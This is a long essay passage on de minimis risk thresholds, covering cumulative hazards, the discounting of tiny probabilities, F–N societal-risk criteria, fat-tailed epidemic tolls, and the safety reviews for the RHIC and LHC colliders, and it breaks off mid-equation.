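If 1,000 hazards each add 0.1% of a person's original risk of dying of cancer, her risk doubles, yet a regulator who checked the hazards one at a time would have dismissed every one. The increase is larger if the regulator updates the background risk along the way. The objective compares a plant with *all other causes* of cancer, which would include the hazards already allowed. Each new hazard could then add 0.1% of a slightly larger number, and after 1,000 of them the risk would be about 2.7 times its starting level (1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7).

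This is an extreme case. Few people face 1,000 such hazards, and many hazards that pass a screen are far below its threshold. If the average hazard were a tenth of the threshold, the total risk would rise by 10%, but the regulator would have to look at the total to know this. Mumpower concluded that one should judge a de minimis strategy by the whole portfolio of risks, and Whipple complained in *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* that the combined effect of multiple risks had received too little attention.

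It is also unclear what counts as one hazard. If a factory releases ten chemicals, each adding 0.05% to the background risk, an inspector who assesses the whole factory finds an added risk of 0.5%, five times the threshold. If she assesses the chemicals separately, all ten pass. The total risk is the same in both cases, so the result depends entirely on how she groups the chemicals. A company that knows the threshold can exploit this by submitting a separate application for each chemical.

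### Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma

Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that the de minimis principle has no place in rational decision making. A regulator can apply the threshold locally, to one town or one chemical, or globally, to everyone affected over time. If every town dismisses the same small risk, a death somewhere among them may be almost certain, which is not negligible. Applying the threshold globally avoids this problem, but the regulator must then consider every other chemical that people will be exposed to, including ones that nobody has invented yet. That takes more time and knowledge than the regulator has, and those limits were the reason for using a threshold.

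One reply is to group hazards by source, so that the inspector adds up everything that comes out of the factory. This stops the company from splitting its application, but 1,000 factories could still pass one at a time. Another reply is to group hazards by decision, so that an official approving a class of products considers the combined effect of the whole class. This has some appeal because she controls the decision, but she will make another one next year, and she could split her decisions just as the company split its chemicals.

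A better reply is to start by limiting the total risk. Suppose an agency is willing to let all minor hazards together add 1% to the background risk, and it expects no more than 1,000 of them. It can set the threshold for each at 0.001% of the background risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson are right that nobody can predict the number of hazards exactly, but the agency needs only a generous upper estimate, and it can lower the threshold if more hazards appear. This seems good enough for practical regulation. However, it means giving up the idea that a risk of a certain size is trivial in itself, because a hazard that is negligible among 1,000 others might not be among 100,000.

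Aven and Seif have defended the principle as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) discussed that defense in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* According to the 2020 article, applying a threshold only when the evidence about a risk is strong does not avoid the dilemma, because the same problems arise at every level of confidence for which someone sets a threshold.

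Another objection from Lundgren and Stefánsson applies only if the regulator gives negligible risks no weight at all. A committee is choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one contains a chemical that could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the risk is below the threshold, the committee must regard the paints as equally good, although the safe paint is obviously better. A defender of thresholds can let the committee use the ignored risk to break ties, but this doesn't help if the safe paint costs a penny more. The committee would then choose the paint that could cause cancer because it is cheaper.

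### Tiny chances of enormous harm

The case for ignoring small probabilities is stronger when the stakes are enormous, because the alternative can look absurd. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* compares a charity that saves one life for certain with one that has a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives. The second saves 10 lives in expectation, so a donor who maximizes expected value must choose it, even though it will almost certainly save nobody. An official who reasons this way about harm could let someone die to remove a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of 10²⁷ deaths. Because a large enough outcome makes up for any probability, however small, anyone who can describe a large enough catastrophe can redirect her work.

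She could avoid this by putting a ceiling on value, so that beyond some point additional deaths hardly matter, but many people find that hard to accept. Or she could treat every probability below a cut-off as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and Bradley Monton, who named it Nicolausian discounting, defended it in 2019. In the simplest version that Kosonen describes, the official assumes that very unlikely outcomes won't happen and maximizes expected value over the rest.

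Suppose the cut-off is one in a million, and a project worth £10 million has a 1 in 2 million chance of killing 100 million people. The expected toll is 50 deaths. At HSE's old value of £1 million per death prevented, the expected loss is £50 million, so the official should reject the project. If she applies the cut-off, she ignores the risk of catastrophe and approves it.

The problem of division arises again with this method. If a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting this year, an analyst could sort the possible floods by exact water height into 10,000 versions, each with a chance of 1 in 10 million. With a cut-off of one in a million, she would ignore every version, and so ignore the flood. Some lotteries consist entirely of outcomes that each fall below the cut-off, and Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that a defender of the method needs some way to distinguish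 these outcomes from the ones it should exclude. Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022) argues that someone who excludes an unlikely event becomes indifferent to how bad it would be, and to whether its probability is small or much smaller.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, propose repairing the rule by ignoring an outcome only if the total chance of that outcome or anything worse is below the cut-off. The analyst applies the corresponding test to unusually good outcomes, and still uses ignored outcomes to break ties. In the dam example, this rule would exclude only the nine highest floods. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, proposes basing risk on how abnormal an event would be instead of how improbable it is. A particular ticket winning a fair lottery is very improbable but not abnormal, so he need not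 ignore it. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*, give three arguments against this version too.

### Ten thousand negligible acts

Neither way of sorting outcomes by probability deals with repetition. Suppose that the operator of a dam can save £100 each morning by skipping an inspection. Each time he does so, there is a 0.9 in 10,000 chance of a flood that kills 1,000 people. He treats any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero, so he skips the inspection. The next morning he faces the same choice and skips it again. After 10,000 mornings, or about 27 years, the chance that there has been a flood is:

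1 − (1 − 0.00009)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 59%

He will have saved at most £1 million. If he had used an ordinary expected value calculation, he would have stopped on the first day, because an expected 0.09 deaths is valued at £90,000 using HSE's figure and the saving is £100.

Lowering the cut-off only makes the series longer. At a cut-off of one in a million, a similar result would take a million acts, which the operators of 1,000 dams would perform in less than three years.

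The operator could instead apply the cut-off to a whole plan of action. But a plan to skip two inspections has a 1.8 in 10,000 chance of causing a flood, so he would have to reject it even though he would approve skipping either inspection on its own. Thinking about the series also weakens the case for any cut-off. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people consider the larger series a choice belongs to, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to always choose the option with the highest expected value.

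### Reckless or timid

Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of dealing with tiny probabilities has a serious drawback. In their story, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and lowers the chance by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades, he has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and he dies that night.

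The general result is that any theory for comparing risky options must have at least one of three features:

- **Recklessness.** It favors giving up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better.
- **Timidity.** It sometimes allows a person to refuse any increase in a prize, however large, to avoid a slight drop in the chance of winning it.
- **Non-transitivity.** It can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

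If a theory is not timid, a larger prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability. A series of gambles, each better than the last, can therefore lead from a guaranteed prize to a much larger one at any probability above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the final gamble must be better than the guaranteed prize, which is recklessness. Most people want to keep transitivity, so they must choose between recklessness and timidity.

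Someone who uses a cut-off is timid, meaning that they can let a tiny difference in probability outweigh any difference in the stakes. With a cut-off of one in a million, they prefer a 0.99 in a million chance of a billion deaths to a 1.01 in a million chance of one death, because they give the first risk no weight. Beckstead and Thomas offer a further argument against timidity. It starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 people, with a further 0.1% chance of saving 999, is clearly better. Each later step multiplies the larger number by 10 and reduces the smaller number by one. After 1,000 steps, the smaller number is zero, so the chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%. Each step was an improvement, yet a timid theory can imply that the final option is no better than the first.

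Recklessness also has problems. In the St. Petersburg game, a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ units of value, where n is the number of flips. The expected winnings are 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. A reckless player values the game above any prize she could win from it, so whatever she wins, she will pay to exchange it for another game. Kosonen shows that if she foresees this, she may pay in advance to prevent the exchange, and so pay for something she could have kept for free.

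In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds by treating the theory as a tool that people can put aside when values become huge. That may be sensible, but it doesn't help a regulator much with ordinary risks. The chance that the devil's last ticket works is more than a million billion times smaller than one in a million, so a person can refuse that ticket and still want an agency to take one-in-a-million risks seriously.

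### A principle or an office rule

These objections are most damaging to a threshold as a principle of rational choice. Such a principle has to hold in every case, so one convincing counterexample can refute it. But a threshold used as an administrative rule only has to work better overall than the alternatives. A speed limit, for example, is still a good rule even though its exact number is somewhat arbitrary and it is occasionally pointless on an empty road.

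One possible defense of a de minimis threshold is that it limits officials' ability to favor the companies they regulate. Officials may be inclined to do this, and cost-benefit analysis gives them plenty of room. Adler doubts that a threshold would constrain them much more than cost-benefit analysis does, because checking whether an agency has estimated a cancer risk correctly is far harder than checking whether a car is doing 55 miles an hour.

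Saving work is a better argument for ignoring small risks, but its strength depends on the agency's costs and the cases it receives. An agency might receive 1,000 cases a year, with a full review costing £50,000 and a quick check £2,000. If the check eliminates 900 cases and the rest get full reviews, the agency spends £7 million instead of £50 million. If 10 of the eliminated cases would have led to measures with a net benefit of £1 million each, the rule still produces a net gain of £33 million. If each measure would have had a net benefit of £5 million, the rule produces a net loss of £7 million.

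Adler worries that the agency can't know which of these situations it is in without doing the full reviews it was trying to avoid. He thinks decision theory has no accepted solution to this problem. In practice, the agency could fully review a random tenth of the cases it dismisses. This would cost £4.5 million a year and find about one mistake a year, so after several years the agency could roughly estimate the losses from the rule. It could also make exceptions for very cheap remedies and keep a running total of the risks it had dismissed.

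This defense works only when the rule saves effort. In the spent fuel case, the NRC staff had already done a cost-benefit analysis when they relied on the health objectives to reject thinning, so the rule could not save them that work. They might have argued that the analysis was too uncertain to use. But to let the rule decide the matter at that point, they needed the principle that a small enough risk does not count, whatever it would cost to remove.

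## Individual risk, collective harm and the size of the exposed population

An agency can apply a threshold for individual risk without knowing how many people run the risk. The NRC wrote its objective for prompt death, 5 in 10 million a year, for people living within a mile of a reactor. Applied to larger groups, the same figure allows far more deaths:

| People exposed | Expected deaths a year |
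|---|---|
| 10,000 (near one plant) | 0.005 |
| 340 million (roughly the United States) | 170 |
| 8.2 billion (roughly the world) | 4,100 |

Near the plant, that is one death every 200 years on average. Each person's risk is equally small in all three cases, so the threshold works well enough as an assurance to individuals. It is a poor guide to how much it is worth spending on prevention, because that depends on the total number of expected deaths.

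### The same risk in three forms

The 4,100 deaths need not happen one at a time. Each of these hazards gives everyone on Earth a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million:

- a defect in a common product that kills 4,100 people every year in separate accidents
- an event that kills 4.1 million people about once every 1,000 years
- an event that kills everyone about once every 2 million years.

For a rare event, a person's yearly risk is the event's frequency multiplied by the share of the population it kills. The second event kills 1 in 2,000 of the world's people, so the risk is 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 2,000, or 5 in 10 million. The third kills everyone, so each person's risk is simply the frequency of the event. Turning this around gives the highest frequency that the threshold allows:

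highest frequency = threshold ÷ share of the population killed

The threshold is therefore lax about small harms spread over many people. A regulator who relied on it would leave the defective product alone, and 4,100 people would die every year even if a cheap part could save them. But the threshold is strict about an event that kills everyone, allowing it a probability of only 1 in 2 million a year, which is 200 times lower than the NRC's benchmark for core damage at a single reactor. The pool fire looked negligible largely because most of the people it would harm lived outside the area that the objective covered, whereas nobody is left out of the count when an event kills everyone.

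The difficulty is in showing that a hazard meets such a strict limit. Investigators can count deaths from a defective product, but nobody can observe a frequency of once in 2 million years, so the estimate has to come from a model. If there is even a 0.05% chance that the model is wrong and the real probability is 1 in 1,000 a year, that alone uses up the whole allowance:

0.05% × 1 in 1,000 = 5 in 10 million

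Very few models of events that have never happened deserve that much confidence. A strict threshold is useful here only if the regulator assumes that a hazard exceeds it until someone shows that it doesn't.

### What American agencies did about population

Some American agencies considered collective harm when deciding which cancer risks to ignore. In *Cancer risk management*, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987) reviewed 132 federal decisions about carcinogens and compared each with the risk estimates officials had at the time. They measured individual risk as the most exposed person's lifetime chance of cancer, and collective risk as the expected number of cancer deaths a year.

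When the expected toll was small, agencies never acted on a lifetime risk below 1 in 10,000. For exposures that reached the whole country, this threshold fell to 1 in a million. The threshold above which they always acted also fell, from about 4 in 1,000 to about 3 in 10,000. Between the two thresholds, the decision depended mainly on cost. Agencies regulated when saving a life cost less than $2 million and otherwise did not, although this finding came from only 23 chemicals.

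Decisions to regulate followed the expected number of cancers more than the number of people exposed. In 58 cases, officials had estimates of both individual risk and population size, with populations from 9,700 to 230 million. Travis and colleagues found no strong correlation in these cases between population size and the likelihood of regulation. For example, when EPA considered radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, it conceded that the risk to the people most exposed "might well have led to a decision to regulate" if it had been the only criterion. But EPA expected less than one death a year, and after weighing that along with cost, it decided not to regulate the emissions.

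This adjustment was much too small to equalize the harm. At a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000, a group of 10,000 people can expect one cancer. At 1 in a million, 230 million people can expect 230. The population has grown 23,000-fold while the threshold has dropped only 100-fold. (Both totals are too high, since most people are exposed to less than the maximum, but the comparison still gives a rough idea.)

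Before 1980, according to the review, agencies generally treated a risk of 1 in a million as negligible for any population. In the 1980s they began to tolerate higher risks in small groups, but they did not become stricter to protect large populations. Almost all the decisions behind the pattern come from the Reagan administration, and the review had to add 19 workplace decisions to fill in the part of the chart with few people at high risk. Travis and colleagues thought the agencies surprisingly consistent, whereas Graham (1995) reported that agencies still differed, both from one another and internally, over which cancer risks were insignificant.

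### Limits on large accidents

Adding up expected deaths accounts for the size of the exposed population, but it treats 100 deaths in one explosion the same as 100 deaths in separate accidents. Some regulators want to be stricter about the explosion. HSE observes that a hazard can pose a low average risk to each person and still be unacceptable in total, and cites the public and political reaction to railway disasters as evidence.

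An F–N criterion limits how often accidents that kill N or more people may happen. In its usual form, the frequency F must satisfy:

F ≤ C ÷ N^α

C is the frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person, and α, called the slope, determines how quickly the limit tightens as N grows. With a slope of 1, which engineers call risk neutral, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a slope of 2, they must be 100 times rarer, which gives large accidents extra weight.

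The British criterion comes from a decision about a cluster of chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to nearby residents, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was just tolerable. HSE used this case to set a limit for major industrial sites, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major hazard sites and since withdrawn, extended this point into a line with a slope of 1, so that the limit for accidents killing N or more people is 0.01 ÷ N a year. The Dutch used 0.001 ÷ N² for industrial installations.

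| Deaths (N or more) | British line, highest yearly frequency | Dutch line, highest yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the Dutch line is 10,000 times stricter than the British one. It is 500 times stricter than the 1 in 2 million that the reactor threshold would allow for an event that kills everyone. The Dutch and British lines differed legally, however. The British line marks what HSE regards as intolerable, while Dutch authorities could accept a risk above their line if they explained why, and also had to justify risks below it. Neither line is a de minimis threshold, though the British guidance included something closer to one, a boundary for "broadly acceptable" societal risk about 100 times lower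 than the British line.

Neither line makes much sense for global catastrophes. If the British line were extended to 8.2 billion deaths, it would allow one such event every 820 billion years, about 60 times the age of the universe. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit other hazards, such as a burst dam.

### Is one large accident worse than many small ones?

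A slope of 2 gives a death in a large accident more weight than a death in a small one. The Dutch line allows accidents that kill ten people once in 100,000 years, an average of 1 death every 10,000 years. It allows accidents that kill 1,000 people once in a billion years, an average of 1 death every million years. Each death in the larger accident therefore has 100 times the weight of a death in the smaller one.

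It is reasonable to give large accidents some extra weight because they can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a community that would otherwise have supported the survivors, and make people distrust a whole industry. But a factor of 100 is hard to defend. A regulator who used it to divide a safety budget could let many people die in small accidents to prevent far fewer expected deaths in a large one.

A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed another way to weight large accidents, which is described in TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in a Dutch engineering textbook. The formula adds the expected number of deaths a year to three times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number of deaths varies from year to year. For the three hazards above, which all have 4,100 expected deaths, it gives about 4,300 for the separate accidents, 390,000 for the event that kills 4.1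 million, and 17 million for the event that kills everyone. The formula separates hazards that an individual-risk threshold treats as identical. But the multiplier of three is a policy choice, and a different multiplier would change the gaps between the results.

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected to F–N lines of any slope, partly because the test depends only on the worst point of a plant's risk curve. A plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people once in 9,000 years fails the British test and causes an expected 0.011 deaths a year. A second plant, whose curve runs 1% below the line up to 1,000 deaths, passes and causes about 0.074 expected deaths a year, nearly seven times as many.

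Evans and Verlander also showed that FN-criterion lines can give inconsistent verdicts. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example in which one system kills 10 people once every 10 years and another kills 100 people once every 100 years. Each exactly meets a limit of 1 ÷ N per year on the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Together they should exactly meet a limit twice as high, but their combined curve reaches at most 55% of that limit. A company that owned both systems could therefore add new hazards that two separate owners could not, so the result depends on how the risks are grouped, much as it did when regulators divided one hazard into several. Evans and Verlander would instead minimize the expected harm from accidents. That approach could still give large accidents extra weight, but the amount would have to be specified.

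British and Dutch regulators have both partly moved away from these lines. In guidance since withdrawn, British regulators preferred expected loss of life as their main measure, because research had questioned applying a mathematical penalty for larger accidents. The guidance also said that HSE did not enforce reductions in purely societal risk. However, HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that judgments about disproportionate cost should take account of large numbers of people dying at once.

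A new Dutch planning law took effect in January 2024. According to Stibbe's *External safety under the Environment and Planning Act*, it marks out zones around hazardous sites where fire, explosion or toxic gas could harm people indoors. The explosion zone around some gas tanks extends 160 metres. Municipalities that allow vulnerable buildings in a zone must take measures to protect them. The limit on individual risk remains 1 in a million a year. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *GS-voorstel beleidsregels externe veiligheid conform de Omgevingswet* (2023) proposed keeping calculations of group risk, and a reference value to compare them with, in the province's own policy.

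### When the average is unstable

Expected harm is a good substitute for an F–N line only if someone can estimate it. For some hazards, most of the expected harm comes from events larger than any on record.

Suppose the chance that an event kills more than x people falls in proportion to 1 ÷ x^α, so the hazard's own F–N curve is a straight line with slope α. If α is 2, events ten times larger are 100 times rarer, so each tenfold increase in size contributes a tenth as much expected harm as the last, and the total quickly approaches a finite limit. If α is 1, every tenfold increase contributes the same amount. If α is below 1, each contributes more than the last, and the expected harm is infinite if nothing limits the size of the event. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed or, more strictly, fat-tailed.

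Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, argued that epidemics behave this way. They collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death alone accounts for about 39% of the deaths, and leaving it out lowers the mean to about 3 million. For the largest epidemics, they estimated α at about 0.6, which means each tenfold step in size contributes about 2.4 times as much expected harm as the one before.

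The mean can't really be infinite, because an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale so that the world's population corresponded to infinity, fitted the curve, and converted the result back. This gave a mean of 7 million deaths. They had developed the method for wars. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applied it to 565 conflicts and found that the true mean was at least 1.5 times the average in the data. It also noted that if the mean were really infinite, humanity would eventually go extinct.

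Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalyzed the same 72 epidemics and disputed the conclusion. He found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits the data equally well, and that epidemics simulated from it were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones. He also noted that the historical record has large gaps, with only one epidemic listed as starting between 735 and 1485.

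Corral is right that the data don't establish an infinite mean, but his alternative still gives a large one. With his fitted values, and deaths in any one epidemic capped at the 7.7 billion people then alive, the mean is roughly 14 million deaths. Depending on the method, the same 72 epidemics support an average of 4.9, 7 or 14 million. If a hazard's estimated risk were just below a threshold, the choice of method could determine whether it passed.

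Taleb (2020) concludes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that nobody should base risk decisions on the expected average when the tail is this heavy. That goes too far if it means ignoring the average, since even a rough lower estimate can show that a hazard is too large to dismiss. But a de minimis threshold requires showing that a hazard is small enough to dismiss. For that, the regulator needs an upper limit on the harm, which a long run of mild years doesn't provide.

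### Large, uncertain and unbounded populations

If someone can count a population, its size causes no special difficulty in defining a threshold. An agency willing to accept one expected death a year among 8.2 billion people can set the annual risk threshold for each person at about 1.2 in 10 billion. That threshold has a clear meaning, even though estimating a risk that precisely may be impossible.

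The size of the exposed population is often uncertain. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical failure. Suppose its maker thinks there is a 90% chance of selling 1,000 cars and a 10% chance of selling 10 million. The most likely outcome is one death a century, but the expected number of cars is about 1 million, which gives an expected toll of 10 deaths a year, 1,000 times as many. A regulator who assumes the most likely population can therefore badly underestimate the expected harm. One remedy is to reopen any exemption if sales pass a set figure. This works for cars because the harm grows slowly and the maker can recall them, but it doesn't work if the harm spreads before anyone has counted the people exposed.

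The exposed population has no upper bound when a harm continues with no known end. A hazard that kills 4,100 people a year will kill 41 million over 10,000 years if the population and the risk stay the same. If the hazard never ends, the death toll keeps growing however small the individual risk is, so no individual risk threshold above zero can keep total deaths below a fixed limit. The collective dose criterion in the NRC's 1990 policy avoided this problem only by counting one year at a time.

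Some lasting hazards have a finite total. If a toll of 4,100 deaths a year halved every 30 years, as it roughly would for a single release of cesium-137, the hazard would kill about 180,000 people in all. For a hazard without a finite total, the analyst must choose a cut-off date or give later deaths less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 4,100 deaths a year forever count as about 137,000 deaths today. At 1%, they count as 410,000. These totals depend on the discount rate as much as on the hazard, so calling either one negligible would be partly a judgment about how much future people matter.

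Extinction raises a different problem because it would also prevent future people from existing. The loss is 8.2 billion lives if only the living count, and about 828 billion if 100 times as many future people count too. For an event with a yearly probability of 1 in 2 million, including future people raises the expected loss from 4,100 lives a year to about 414,000, while the risk to each living person stays the same. Cirillo and Taleb obtained a finite mean by capping losses at the number of people alive, so anyone who also counts future people has to find another cap or do without one.

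## Thresholds for hazards that could reach everyone

Applying a threshold of 1 in 2 million a year for an event that kills everyone requires showing that a real hazard meets it. Physicists at Los Alamos faced this problem in the 1940s, when they wondered whether an atomic bomb might set off a chain reaction in the air or the oceans. A team there used well-established physics to argue that it would not, but gave no probability. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told an interviewer later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

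Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced that figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested to him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Compton had set a threshold without a real estimate to compare with it, while Bethe relied on a physical argument and saw no use for a probability. Physicists reviewing the safety of particle colliders later tried both probability thresholds and physical arguments.

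### Collisions that nature has already made

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, was built to accelerate gold nuclei to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. It started up in 2000. After some public alarm in 1999, the laboratory commissioned a review by four physicists. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, examined three ways a collision might destroy the Earth.

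The first was a black hole, which they dismissed because gravity would be far too weak in such collisions. The second was a change in empty space itself. If space is not in its lowest-energy state, a violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The physicists could not rule this out by theory alone, so they used cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space:

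1. Cosmic rays collide naturally at energies at least as high as the collider's.
2. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in places from which a disaster would already have reached us.
3. None of them caused one. If each collision had much more than a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of doing so, a disaster would almost certainly have happened by now.
4. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so its total risk is at most roughly:

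2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

The third scenario, the creation of a strangelet, was harder to rule out. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing "strange" quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A dangerous one would absorb nuclei and convert them, and eventually the whole planet, into more strange matter. This could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to absorb nuclei, those lumps had a negative charge, and the collider could make them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these conditions unlikely.

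They also pointed to the Moon, where iron nuclei from space have struck iron in the surface about 10²⁸ times without turning it into strange matter. But heavier nuclei like gold are much rarer in cosmic rays. A strangelet made on the Moon would also be moving fast and might break up before it stopped, whereas one made in a head-on collision at RHIC could be almost at rest. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, addressed the speed problem by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Some of the resulting strangelets would be slow, and forming stars would sweep them up. Those stars would then explode, and astronomers see too few explosions for this to be common.

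This argument has a gap too. As Jaffe and colleagues noted, a strangelet might decay before it reached a star but survive long enough to do damage on Earth. Kent (2000) examined several such loopholes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, but added that they did not weaken the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

### What a small bound allows

Kent's best-known criticism grants the physicists their numbers. He multiplied each bound by the 6 billion people then alive:

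| Source of the strangelet bound | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favorable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon, intermediate assumptions | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Moon, least favorable assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Dar and colleagues called their main result "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent replied that nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. De Rujula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, but regulators routinely multiply risk by population for chemicals and reactors. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a much weaker bound, a 1 in 10,000 risk of destroying the Earth, left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, its writers removed the phrase,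 tightened the bounds tenfold and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. They said they relied on the theoretical arguments.

The figures in the table are upper bounds, and Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero. The Moon's survival shows only that disasters are too rare to have destroyed it so far. Even if the weakest bound were the true risk, the Moon would have had about a 37% chance of lasting this long. So these bounds cannot show that the risk is negligible, though another argument might.

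Kent also proposed a threshold of his own. British guidance on radioactive waste aimed for a yearly risk below one in a million for the most exposed group, and he took a typical accident to kill about five people. Spreading the same expected harm over everyone alive gives:

1 in 1 million × 5 ÷ 6 billion ≈ 1 in 10¹⁵ a year

Counting the people who would otherwise live during the next billion years tightens Kent's limit on yearly extinction risk from 1 in 10¹⁵ to about 1 in 10²². The first figure has less basis in existing policy than he suggests. He derives it from a British limit on the risk to each member of a small group, which he turns into a cap on total expected deaths. If regulators instead gave everyone on Earth the same individual protection, they would allow a yearly extinction risk of one in a million, a billion times higher than the first figure.

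Some people at the laboratories preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent objected that one risk does not justify adding another, avoidable one. The test has the same weakness as other comparisons with background risk, and governments are working on ways to deflect asteroids.

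### Black holes and dense stars

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008 at the European laboratory CERN, revived the question of whether a collider could make a dangerous black hole. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the safety argument kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN group answered that any such black hole would evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody has observed directly. In 2004 one of the pioneers of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned that theory.

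Johnson thinks this history could be a sign that the reviewers were working toward a fixed conclusion. It could also be what careful reviewers do when they learn that an argument is weak.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), a new review commissioned by CERN, began by counting the cosmic rays energetic enough to match an LHC collision. They hit each square centimeter of the Earth at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per second, which adds up to more than 3 × 10²² collisions over the Earth's whole surface and its 4.5 billion years. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors. Cosmic rays have therefore already caused the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs on Earth, and about a billion on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area.

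The reviewers acknowledged a flaw in the comparison. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC could be slow enough to stay. The Earth would stop an electrically charged black hole in either case. The worry was therefore a black hole that was both stable and neutral.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assumed that Hawking radiation fails and that such objects exist. What happens next depends on the distance over which extra dimensions would strengthen gravity:

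- **Below about 20 nanometers,** a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first.
- **Above about 1.5 nanometers,** white dwarfs and neutron stars would be in trouble. These stars are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole, which would then destroy them in much less than a billion years. Astronomers observe stars of this kind that are older than that.

Both arguments apply between 1.5 and 20 nanometers, which leaves no gap between them. Where Giddings and Mangano were uncertain, they assumed the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

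This is a good answer to Kent's kind of objection because it is meant to show that any black hole capable of destroying the Earth soon would already have destroyed stars that still exist. It doesn't rely on a small probability that someone can multiply by the world's population. For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues relied on RHIC measurements, which fitted a model where higher energies make strangelets less likely.

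A panel of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee endorsed the argument in the *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, but noted that the white dwarf argument would need more work before anyone applied it to much more powerful colliders. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) took up that work in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy.

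### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a convincing physical argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the argument being sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

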